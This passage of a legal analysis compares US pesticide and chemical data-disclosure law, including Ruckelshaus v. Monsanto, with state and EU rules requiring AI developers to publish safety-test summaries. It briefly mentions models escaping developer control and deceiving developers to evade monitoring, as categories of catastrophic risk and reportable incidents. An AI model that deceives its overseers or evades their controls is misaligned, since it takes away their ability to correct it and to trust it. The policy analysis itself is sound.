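- Once both periods are over, anyone can rely on the study for free. Journal articles and government studies are free from the start.

Suppose a company submits a cancer study of a new weedkiller in January 2020, and EPA registers the product in January 2022. Competitors need the company's permission to rely on the study until January 2032. They must then offer compensation until January 2035, after which they owe nothing. The company can extend its exclusive period by one year for every three minor uses it adds to the registration, up to three years. Minor uses include those for which there are too few effective alternatives.

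If the companies cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets one, and they split the arbitrator's fee. EPA takes no part, and courts can review the award only for fraud or other misconduct. The data owner can ask EPA to cancel the registration of a competitor that refuses to arbitrate or pay.

An applicant can cite everything relevant in EPA's files, including reports it has never seen. Keeping a study secret therefore does not stop a competitor from relying on it, and a study can be published without giving competitors the right to rely on it.

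### What the public can see under FIFRA

Section 10(d), as reproduced in OpenJurist's *7 U.S.C. § 136H*, gives the public access to information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of tests on a registered pesticide, and about the pesticide's effects on living things and its behavior in the environment. Under a separate sentence, the payment rules govern the use of the data for registration.

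Like TSCA, FIFRA protects manufacturing processes, but it also protects quality control processes and details of inert ingredients. Inert ingredients, such as solvents, dissolve, dilute or stabilize the active ingredient. A company can keep an inert ingredient's identity and percentage confidential, along with the methods for measuring it. EPA can disclose any of this information if necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

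Section 10(g) bars EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to any business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, unless the company consents. The ban covers American businesses that also operate abroad, as well as anyone who intends to pass the data on to such a business. People who want to inspect the data must sign a statement that they will not pass it on in this way, and lying in the statement is a crime. EPA must also tell the company who received its data and whom they represent. The ban has an exception for public proceedings on whether a pesticide causes unreasonable harm.

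EPA gives proprietary studies to requesters who sign its *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026), according to the agency's *Limitations on Disclosing Pesticide Information*. The form was still in use in July 2026.

EPA's October 1984 *Explanation of the Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* describes what signing means in practice. Congress wanted to stop competitors from using the data to register pesticides in other countries. In EPA's view, it is therefore unlawful to sign while intending to publish a whole, previously unpublished toxicity study. Brief excerpts, summaries and critiques are allowed, because a foreign regulator would probably not accept them in place of the study. EPA took no position on whether people have further duties once they receive the data. It warned that the company might sue if a study reached a foreign competitor, and suggested storing the data securely.

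| | FIFRA section 10 | TSCA section 14 |
|---|---|---|
| When safety data lose protection | Once EPA has registered the pesticide | Once the chemical is on sale, or if it is under a testing or notice requirement |
| Process information | Protected, along with quality control processes | Protected |
| Ingredients | Identity and percentage of inert ingredients protected | Proportions of a mixture protected |
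| Who can receive the data | People who affirm that they are not acting for a foreign or multinational producer | Anyone |
| Use in a competitor's application | Left to FIFRA's rules on permission and payment | Not addressed in section 14 |

TSCA can make a study public before EPA has decided on a new chemical, whereas section 10(d) covers only pesticides that are or have been registered. The current text of TSCA section 14, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, contains nothing like section 10(g). A toxicologist who obtains a study under TSCA can post the whole report online so that others can check her criticism of it. If she signed the form to obtain a pesticide study, she could publish her criticism, but she could not sign it intending to post the study too.

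When EPA uses a pesticide study for a TSCA purpose, the study may lose its protection as confidential business information but remain subject to the disclosure restrictions in section 10(g). EPA explained in its 2023 regulations that it sees no conflict between the two, because section 10(g) restricts disclosure for a reason other than business confidentiality.

### What Monsanto submitted

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a company typically spent $5 million to $15 million a year for several years developing a potential pesticide, and that the process could take 14 to 22 years. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted under FIFRA. It also used the data to develop other products and kept them under strict security because they would have been valuable to competitors.

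Monsanto challenged both the public's access to its data and EPA's use of the data to assess competitors' applications. A federal district court in Missouri ruled for the company in 1983. It held that competitors were getting "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and that publication would effectively destroy the company's property. The judge saw little public benefit in disclosure, since people could rely on EPA's approval of the pesticide and its label. He barred EPA from applying the challenged provisions.

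### Why the data counted as property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. It does not define property, so the Supreme Court looked to Missouri law, which treated trade secrets as property. Missouri's definition included any "compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Test results can fit this definition even if they reveal nothing about how a company makes its product.

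Blackmun pointed out that trade secrets resemble other property. An owner can sell them or place them in a trust, and in a bankruptcy they pass to the bankruptcy trustee. But an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right.

EPA had conceded that much of the data contained or related to trade secrets, so the Court did not have to examine each study. A company without such a concession would have to prove that its data qualified as trade secrets. The Court also rejected EPA's argument that FIFRA overrode Missouri's property law, because if Congress could cancel a property right this way, the ban on taking property without payment would mean little.

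### Three periods and three promises

The Court treated the data as property, but the government can restrict the use of property without taking it. The Court therefore asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation, backed by its investment, that EPA would keep the data secret and not use them to review competitors' applications. The answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each study.

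| Date of submission | What FIFRA promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Secrecy for formulas, but nothing on safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use for competitors without consent | Yes |
| After September 30, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and payment, with most safety data open to the public | No |

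#### Before the 1972 amendments

The Department of Agriculture ran the program until 1970 and in practice did not publish safety data. The Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law, punished officials who disclosed trade secrets without legal authority. Blackmun held that neither amounted to a promise to Monsanto. He reasoned that Congress could always authorize disclosure later, and that a company in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have expected that it might.

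Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with this part of the decision. She thought a criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the provision Congress added in 1972, which penalized officials only if they intended to defraud. She also distinguished EPA's internal use of a study, which could help a competitor in the United States, from publication, which could hurt Monsanto in foreign markets too.

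O'Connor more accurately described what companies expected before 1972, since the government had been keeping their safety data secret. The majority focused more on what companies were entitled to expect, and it required an explicit promise of secrecy.

#### Between 1972 and 1978

The 1972 amendments contained such a promise. A company could mark data as trade secrets when it submitted them, and if EPA agreed, the agency could not publish the data or use them for a competitor without the company's consent. EPA argued that the protection covered only a narrow range of information, mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Several companies sued and won rulings that health and safety data could also be trade secrets. These rulings kept EPA from publishing much of the evidence behind its decisions, which was one reason Congress changed the law in 1978.

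The Court held that breaking the promise could be a taking if Monsanto had marked the data as trade secrets and they qualified as such under Missouri law. A competitor's payment for EPA's use of the data might cover Monsanto's whole loss, and then the government would owe nothing. But FIFRA provides no payment for publication, so Monsanto would have to seek money from the government under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims.

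The Court did not award Monsanto anything, because it was too early to say whether the company had suffered an uncompensated loss. It also lifted the lower court's ban on disclosure, because a company normally cannot stop the government from taking property for a lawful public purpose if compensation is available afterwards.

#### After the 1978 amendments

From 1978 on, companies knew before they submitted a study how EPA could use and disclose it. Blackmun wrote that a company that accepts those terms in exchange for the economic advantages of registration has not had its property taken, as long as the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto argued that the terms were an unconstitutional condition on a valuable benefit. The Court answered that if the company valued the secrecy of its data more than American sales, it could choose to sell a pesticide only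 in foreign markets.

Blackmun also disagreed with the lower court about the public benefit of disclosure. He held that Congress was entitled to decide how much disclosure the public needed, and that disclosure can provide "an effective check on the decisionmaking processes of EPA". It can also help people judge risks particular to their own use of a pesticide. For example, a label written for everyone may not include the high-dose animal test results relevant to a farmworker with unusually high exposure.

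### Future and past submissions under a new rule

A new disclosure rule modeled on TSCA's would be safest under *Monsanto* if it applied only to studies that companies submitted after it took effect. The companies would know the terms in advance, and the government could defend the rule as a way to inform people about risks. A rule that required companies to hand over secrets without giving them a license or any other benefit would be harder to defend in court, because Blackmun relied on an exchange in which Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide.

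The government might have to compensate companies for publishing reports they had already submitted if a law or written agreement guaranteed confidentiality when an agency collected them. An agency's habit of keeping reports secret would probably not be enough to require compensation, and neither would a rule allowing companies to claim confidentiality, because the agency might reject the claim.

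Congress avoided most of this problem in TSCA by including the exception for health studies in the original Act. A company that submitted a rat study in 1985 could not reasonably expect EPA to keep the results secret. It has a better argument about the chemical's name. The 1983 exception let a name stay confidential if readers did not need it, and the company might call that an explicit promise. EPA could reply that it had always kept the power to decide which names readers needed.

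*Monsanto* also limits the losses a company can claim for. Blackmun explained in a footnote that a trade secret is valuable because competitors lack it. If publication reveals harmful side effects and customers stop buying the product, the company has lost sales but not its advantage over competitors, and the government owes no compensation. Inhance's fear that people would use its PFAS results to turn customers against its containers is largely a fear of losing sales in this way. Its claim that competitors could copy its research is the kind that *Monsanto* recognizes.

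### Use of published studies abroad

The chemical industry now makes a similar argument about TSCA. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) wrote that companies spend millions of dollars on health and safety studies, and that more and more countries require such data before a chemical can enter their markets. A company that already has a study can charge others for the right to use it. They argued that the reports will become worthless for this purpose if EPA routinely posts them in full.

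They also described a problem with studies that several companies own together. The agreements companies use to share data for REACH often bar an owner from giving a report to anyone else, including a government, unless the law requires it. A company that volunteers such a report to EPA could therefore break its contract. If the company doesn't volunteer it, EPA has to issue an order or a subpoena, or go without the study in the meantime.

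Bergeson and colleagues gave no example of a competitor using a report published by EPA to register a chemical abroad, but the risk is plausible. Under an OECD system, countries accept safety data produced for one another's regulators, so a study written for EPA may meet the scientific requirements of a regulator elsewhere. EPA cited this system when it required companies to use OECD templates.

But a regulator can accept a study as sound science and still check whether the applicant has the right to use it, as US regulators do for pesticides under FIFRA's payment rules. A foreign regulator could require applicants to show that they own a study or have the owner's permission, so a downloaded copy would not be enough. Congress cannot impose that requirement on other countries, so companies could lose income where a regulator asks only for the report. The size of the loss depends on how many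 countries do that and how much companies earn there from sharing data, and Bergeson and colleagues estimated neither.

They proposed several ways to limit disclosure. EPA could publish its own detailed summaries, as it does for pesticides, or let people read full reports in a room where they could not copy them. It could also make readers sign confidentiality agreements with the companies, or let companies redact parts that are not critical to interpreting a report. They acknowledged that redacted reports might not give other people enough information.

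A summary by EPA would be more independent than the company-written European summaries in the Pigment Violet 29 dispute. But readers could not use it to find EPA's own mistakes, such as overlooking a group of sick animals. A reading room would let them look for such mistakes, although they would struggle to reanalyze hundreds of individual results without a copy. A confidentiality agreement could be worse, because a reader who found an error might not be free to show the evidence for it.

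The proposals also conflict with the text of TSCA, so Congress would have to change the law to adopt them. Under the 2024 ruling, the data behind an evaluation are part of the study, and EPA cannot refuse a request for them as confidential business information just because the company wants to sell access. If Congress wanted to protect sales of data abroad, a version of section 10(g) would be less damaging than releasing only summaries, because independent scientists could read the full study. It would still make open debate harder, because those scientists could not plan to publish the study alongside their findings.

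Bergeson and colleagues cited a July 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington in support of the industry's position. The court held that a company's duty to report a substantial risk gives EPA a right to be informed but no property interest in the information. Bergeson and colleagues inferred that EPA should disclose studies only in ways that preserve the owner's property. That does not follow, because the ruling did not concern what EPA may publish. Monsanto also owned its data, but it could not object when EPA disclosed them on terms the company had known in advance.

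### Whether publication discourages testing

If studies lose value when EPA publishes them, companies may run fewer of them. A company may decide not to pay for research that competitors can use for free, or it may prefer not to find out that its product is harmful.

TSCA gives companies some reason not to test their chemicals. They can generally file a premanufacture notice without running tests, but a company that voluntarily runs a test and finds birth defects in rats may have to send EPA a substantial risk notice. EPA could then restrict the chemical, customers could leave, and injured workers could use the results in court. A company that never runs the test avoids these immediate consequences, though EPA may still restrict its chemical for lack of information.

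Secrecy would spare the company only some of these consequences. The company would still have to report the birth defects to EPA, and EPA could still restrict the chemical. Confidentiality would mainly protect the company from customers, competitors and people who might sue. A disclosure rule therefore accounts for only part of what deters a company from testing for hazards.

In 2012, Earthjustice cited a figure that more than 80% of TSCA notices included no health and safety study. This is good evidence that the notice requirement does not produce much testing by itself.

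The figure does not show that disclosure caused the lack of studies. Companies might not test because tests are expensive, they expect to sell little of the chemical, or EPA lets them file without results. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require knowing how many studies the same companies would have run if EPA had kept the results secret. Disclosure would have made little difference if that number were also below 20 per 100 notices, but it would have discouraged a great deal of testing if the number were 50.

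TSCA's history does not allow a simple comparison of testing with and without the disclosure rule, because the rule has been in the Act since 1976. Companies also weakened the rule for decades by keeping chemical names secret. With the name hidden, bad results would have brought a company less publicity than a fully open study, yet many companies still filed notices without tests. This suggests that companies had other important reasons not to test, though they could not be sure the names would stay secret.

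Monsanto's conduct is some evidence that companies will keep testing pesticides when the public can see the results. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Monsanto kept expanding its research and submitting data after the 1978 amendments. However, Monsanto was fighting the amendments in court during those years and may have expected to win. It also had to submit the data to sell its pesticides, and it got ten years of exclusive use of the data on new active ingredients. The example supports publishing results when the law requires tests and rewards the companies that run them, but it is poor evidence about tests that a company can choose to skip.

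Disclosure is most likely to harm optional research. A company might run the standard toxicity tests that EPA orders but skip an additional study of an unusual effect, because a bad result would become public and nobody would notice the missing study. Congress can reduce this incentive by requiring more tests or rewarding additional ones, as it did when it offered pesticide companies longer exclusive use of their data for adding minor uses. Publicity can also encourage testing, since a company with a safer product can show customers the full results.

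The effect of the disclosure rule therefore depends partly on how readily EPA demands data. At a Senate hearing on a draft TSCA bill on March 4, 2026, Richard Engler, who co-wrote the 2019 article, testified for an industry coalition that missing data were not causing the delays in reviewing new chemicals. Michal Freedhoff, who had led EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, warned that the draft could prevent EPA from obtaining data it needed, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). For chemicals already on the market, Beveridge & Diamond expected in June that EPA would probably order no more tests until it had reviewed the existing studies that companies must submit in 2027.

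## What AI developers must publish about safety tests, and what they may withhold

Under TSCA, the public can obtain the data behind a toxicity test, and the company can withhold little from the study beyond its manufacturing process and the proportions of its mixtures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their safety tests, but not the data, and these laws let developers redact trade secrets. The European Union requires fuller reports, but most of their contents go only to its regulator.

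As of December 2026, California's law was in force. New York's was due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits that Illinois requires were due to begin a year later.

### Which models and risks the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their wording, which comes from California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies that have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

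The laws cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

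TSCA's definition of a health and safety study has no such threshold. A developer that tests whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice has studied an effect on health in the ordinary sense. But bad advice harms people one at a time, so the state laws would not normally require the developer to publish anything about the test.

### What developers must test and publish

SB 53 requires each large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about those risks and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not list specific tests, but the developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework commits the company to testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, the company breaks the law by skipping that test. The company can drop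 the test by changing its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments that the framework called for, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can put this information in its system card, the report that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. A frontier developer with less revenue must also publish a report, but only on basic matters such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

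Developers have a duty to publish only when they release a model. If a developer tests a model, finds it too dangerous and keeps it inside the company, it does not have to tell the public anything about the results. California may still learn something, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

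A bad test result does not trigger an immediate report either. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," but an incident must involve actual harm to qualify, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. A chemical company that learned from a rat study that its product presented a substantial risk would have to notify EPA at once, but SB 53 places no equivalent duty on an AI company that learns from an evaluation that its model could help someone make a nerve agent.

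### Redactions and what a summary leaves out

A California developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. It must also keep the redacted information for five years.

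These grounds are much wider than TSCA's two limits in one respect. Under TSCA, a study's results stay open even when they have commercial value, but SB 53 has no such rule. A developer may redact a test result under SB 53 if it can show that the result is itself a trade secret and that the redaction is needed to protect it.

Neither of TSCA's two limits on disclosure concerns security, but the security grounds for withholding AI test details are easier to defend. A full report on a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge could include the questions, the model's best answers and the methods that got past its safeguards. Some of that could help an attacker, unlike the number of water fleas killed in a chemical toxicity test.

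Redaction may matter less than what a developer chooses to write. Suppose a developer's model correctly answers 140 of 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses. If the developer published the full report with the number 140 blacked out, it would have to explain why. It would owe no explanation if it instead published a summary saying that the model stayed below the company's risk threshold, because it would have redacted nothing. SB 53 does not say how detailed a summary must be, so the developer can avoid having to give reasons by writing a short one.

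The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that reported five tests with reassuring results and left out a sixth with an alarming one could break this rule. Only the Attorney General can sue, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. To do so, the Attorney General would first need some reason to suspect that the sixth test existed.

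No California agency routinely checks redactions. EPA receives the full study along with the public copy and can compare them, but SB 53 does not require developers to send the state an unredacted version of what they publish. Public-records law therefore cannot apply to the unredacted version unless the state obtains it some other way, such as in an investigation.

The state holds the summaries on internal use, reports of safety incidents and whistleblower reports, and SB 53 exempts all of them from the California Public Records Act. The exemption covers whole documents, so California officials, unlike EPA, do not have to separate out the parts that contain no secrets. The legislature explained the exemption by finding that the records may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, the public will get annual reports with anonymized,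 aggregated information about incidents.

### What New York took out of its law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Those changes, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the Act's original article with one modeled closely on SB 53.

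The original version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to TSCA's idea of "underlying information". It required large developers to record and keep information on the specific tests they used and the results, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* says developers also had to publish a redacted safety protocol and give the unredacted copy to the state Attorney General and homeland security division on request.

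The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains neither duty. It requires developers to publish the same summaries as in California, lets them redact on the same grounds and requires them to explain redactions to the same extent. Developers must keep information redacted from published documents for five years, but the law no longer contains a general duty to preserve test records. The five-year rule would not cover results that a developer leaves out of its summary, because those results have not been redacted.

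The amended act differs from California's in some ways. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the program. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. The act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public-records law, but the clause on internal use mistakenly cites section 1421 instead of section 1422, which contains the duty to send the assessments. A requester might try to use this mistake to obtain them, but the act elsewhere requires the office to receive these summaries confidentially and restrict access to them.

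Section 1429 matters more for disclosure. It lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require a minimum level of detail in summaries, or to have developers file the unredacted versions. Companies would probably argue that the legislature deliberately removed such a duty in March 2026. The office could answer that the same legislature gave it the power to add duties.

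### The Illinois auditors

The law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tried to fill this gap with outside auditors in Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer may ban note-taking and copying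 and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans misleading statements and requires redactions to be necessary. An auditor could therefore compare a published summary with the full results, or ask whether a blacked-out figure was a trade secret. The other two state laws give no one outside the company a similar right. But the act does not require the auditor to examine every redaction, repeat any tests or judge whether the model is safe.

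The developer then decides what to redact from the auditor's report. It must publish a high-level summary and the redacted report within 30 days, and it sends the same redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If either office asks for access to the report, the act again provides for a redacted version. If an auditor concluded that the developer had hidden a bad result without good reason, the developer might redact part of that conclusion too, though it would have to justify doing so.

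The Illinois AI act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds, along with the auditor's notes and working papers, from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The provision is odd because the AI act never requires the company to hand over the unredacted report. Its main effect is that if officials obtain one, the public cannot get it through a records request.

Developers in Illinois must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare results across companies if the summaries contained enough figures. EPA has a similar aim in requiring companies to enter health data in OECD templates, but it also specifies the fields they must fill in.

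### The European Union's confidential reports

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is stricter about testing. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 53 requires companies to keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

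The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they meet the Act's requirements by other adequate means. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains how it assessed and reduced the risks and why it considers them acceptable. The signatory may redact this report only where national security law requires it.

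The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. As in the United States, the company first decides what to remove, but the AI Office has the full report and can see what is missing.

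Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. It protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as public and national security, and makes no exception for safety test results. Someone could request a Model Report from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission could refuse, however, if disclosure would undermine commercial interests and no overriding public interest required it. This question would have to be argued separately for each report, whereas Congress settled it in advance for health studies under TSCA.

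| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests required | Those in the developer's own framework | Same as California | Same as California | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing |
| What the public gets | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Summaries and a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary for systemic risk |
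| What the regulator gets | Confidential summaries on internal use | Same as California | The same summaries and the redacted audit report | Unredacted Model Report |
| Who redacts the public version | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Reasons for redactions | Required, as far as security and secrecy permit | Same as California | Same as California | The Code sets no specific duty |
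| Who can check redactions | No routine check | No routine check | Auditor | AI Office |
| Public-records access to unredacted material | The state normally has no copy | The state normally has no copy | Exempt if the state obtains the audit report | Possible, subject to exceptions |

### How much developers publish

The California legislature found that publishing frameworks was already standard practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Several surveys from 2025 and early 2026 support that finding, although they measure different things.

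The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, using public documents and a questionnaire. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that reports no tests ran none or ran them without reporting them.

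*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators of openness about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed some of the indicators and added companies they had not scored before, so the drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. Most of the indicators do not concern safety tests.

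The figures are lower still for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing or programming with limited supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these agents run on models with detailed system cards, but a test of the model alone may not show what happens when a company connects it to a browser and someone's email account.

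These surveys mostly describe what companies published before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has worked. Researchers also cannot compare what a company published with what it found, because nobody outside the company has the complete results. Hampshire Research used EPA's files to work out how often chemical companies hid a substance's name. A similar study of AI developers would need records that American developers do not have to submit.

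### Federal proposals

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors on September 29, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord gives the public no right to test results.

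The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides state AI laws where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

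The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require large developers to publish a framework, reports on each model and a redacted annual audit (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A company could redact information about its trade secrets, cybersecurity and "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term broad enough to cover many of the safeguards that a safety test examines.

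Whenever a company redacted a publication, however, it would have to send the unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could set standards for the reasons companies give for redacting. The bill would therefore let a regulator compare the two versions, as EPA can. Its audit provisions would require the company to give the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, although the general rule on redactions seems to entitle the official to the full one.

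FOIA would normally apply to the unredacted reports once a federal agency held them. But the Commerce Department could still withhold confidential test results under Exemption 4, unless Congress made that exemption unavailable for those results, as it did for health studies in TSCA.

The bill would probably also stop states from copying TSCA's rule for AI evaluations. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the clause is aimed at.

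Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released an outline under which federal law would override only less protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet published the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

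Democrats won control of both houses in November, so Trahan's version has a better chance in the Congress that begins in January 2027. If it passed, a state could require developers to publish full test results and argue that its law was more protective. A developer might reply that publishing the details of a weapons test protects nobody. The outcome would depend on who interprets "more protective".

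### xAI's suit over training data

Developers have also challenged disclosure laws in court. The main case concerns California's AB 2013, which covers training data rather than safety tests. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

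Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, to block AB 2013, California's law requiring disclosures about generative AI training data. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would reveal its methods to competitors. The company claimed that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to satisfy due process.

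A federal district court in California refused to block the state's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. The judge found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on its property claim as filed. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but a company has to identify its secret specifically enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field, and xAI had not done so. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes, for example, that xAI had not claimed that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

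This part of the ruling is narrow, because xAI or another developer could file a more detailed complaint. Monsanto did not face this difficulty, because EPA had made a concession about Monsanto's data. An AI developer that wants to protect its test results will have to explain how a competitor could use them. That would be easier for a new testing method than for a statement that the model failed 12 of 50 tests.

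xAI came closer to winning on free speech. It asked the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The court treated the required summary as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier standard for the state to meet.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that the free-speech organization filed on July 22 in support of transparency. CAIDP, another group that supports the law, reported in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the court expected to rule later in the year and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Their efforts suggest that a company can write the summary without giving away its most valuable secrets, but they may also mean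 that the summaries reveal little.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers xAI's case worth following even though the law is modest, because the complaint previews constitutional arguments. Those arguments would apply to some laws on safety tests more than others. SB 53 and similar laws let developers redact trade secrets, so a developer would struggle to show that these laws take its property. Developers could raise that claim again if a rule removed this protection from test results, as TSCA does for health studies.

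The free-speech argument could be stronger against safety reports than against AB 2013, because a developer's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe involves judgment and prediction, while a list of datasets is factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that these reports went beyond commercial speech because they forced companies to express views on contested subjects. A developer could argue that a required opinion on catastrophic risk is similar.

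California could answer that a safety assessment describes the developer's own product and helps customers decide whether to use it. It could also point out that SB 53 lets each company define its own risk thresholds, so the state does not dictate what the company concludes. Developers would have less to object to if a law required them to publish only test conditions and results, because these are facts and readers could judge the risk themselves.

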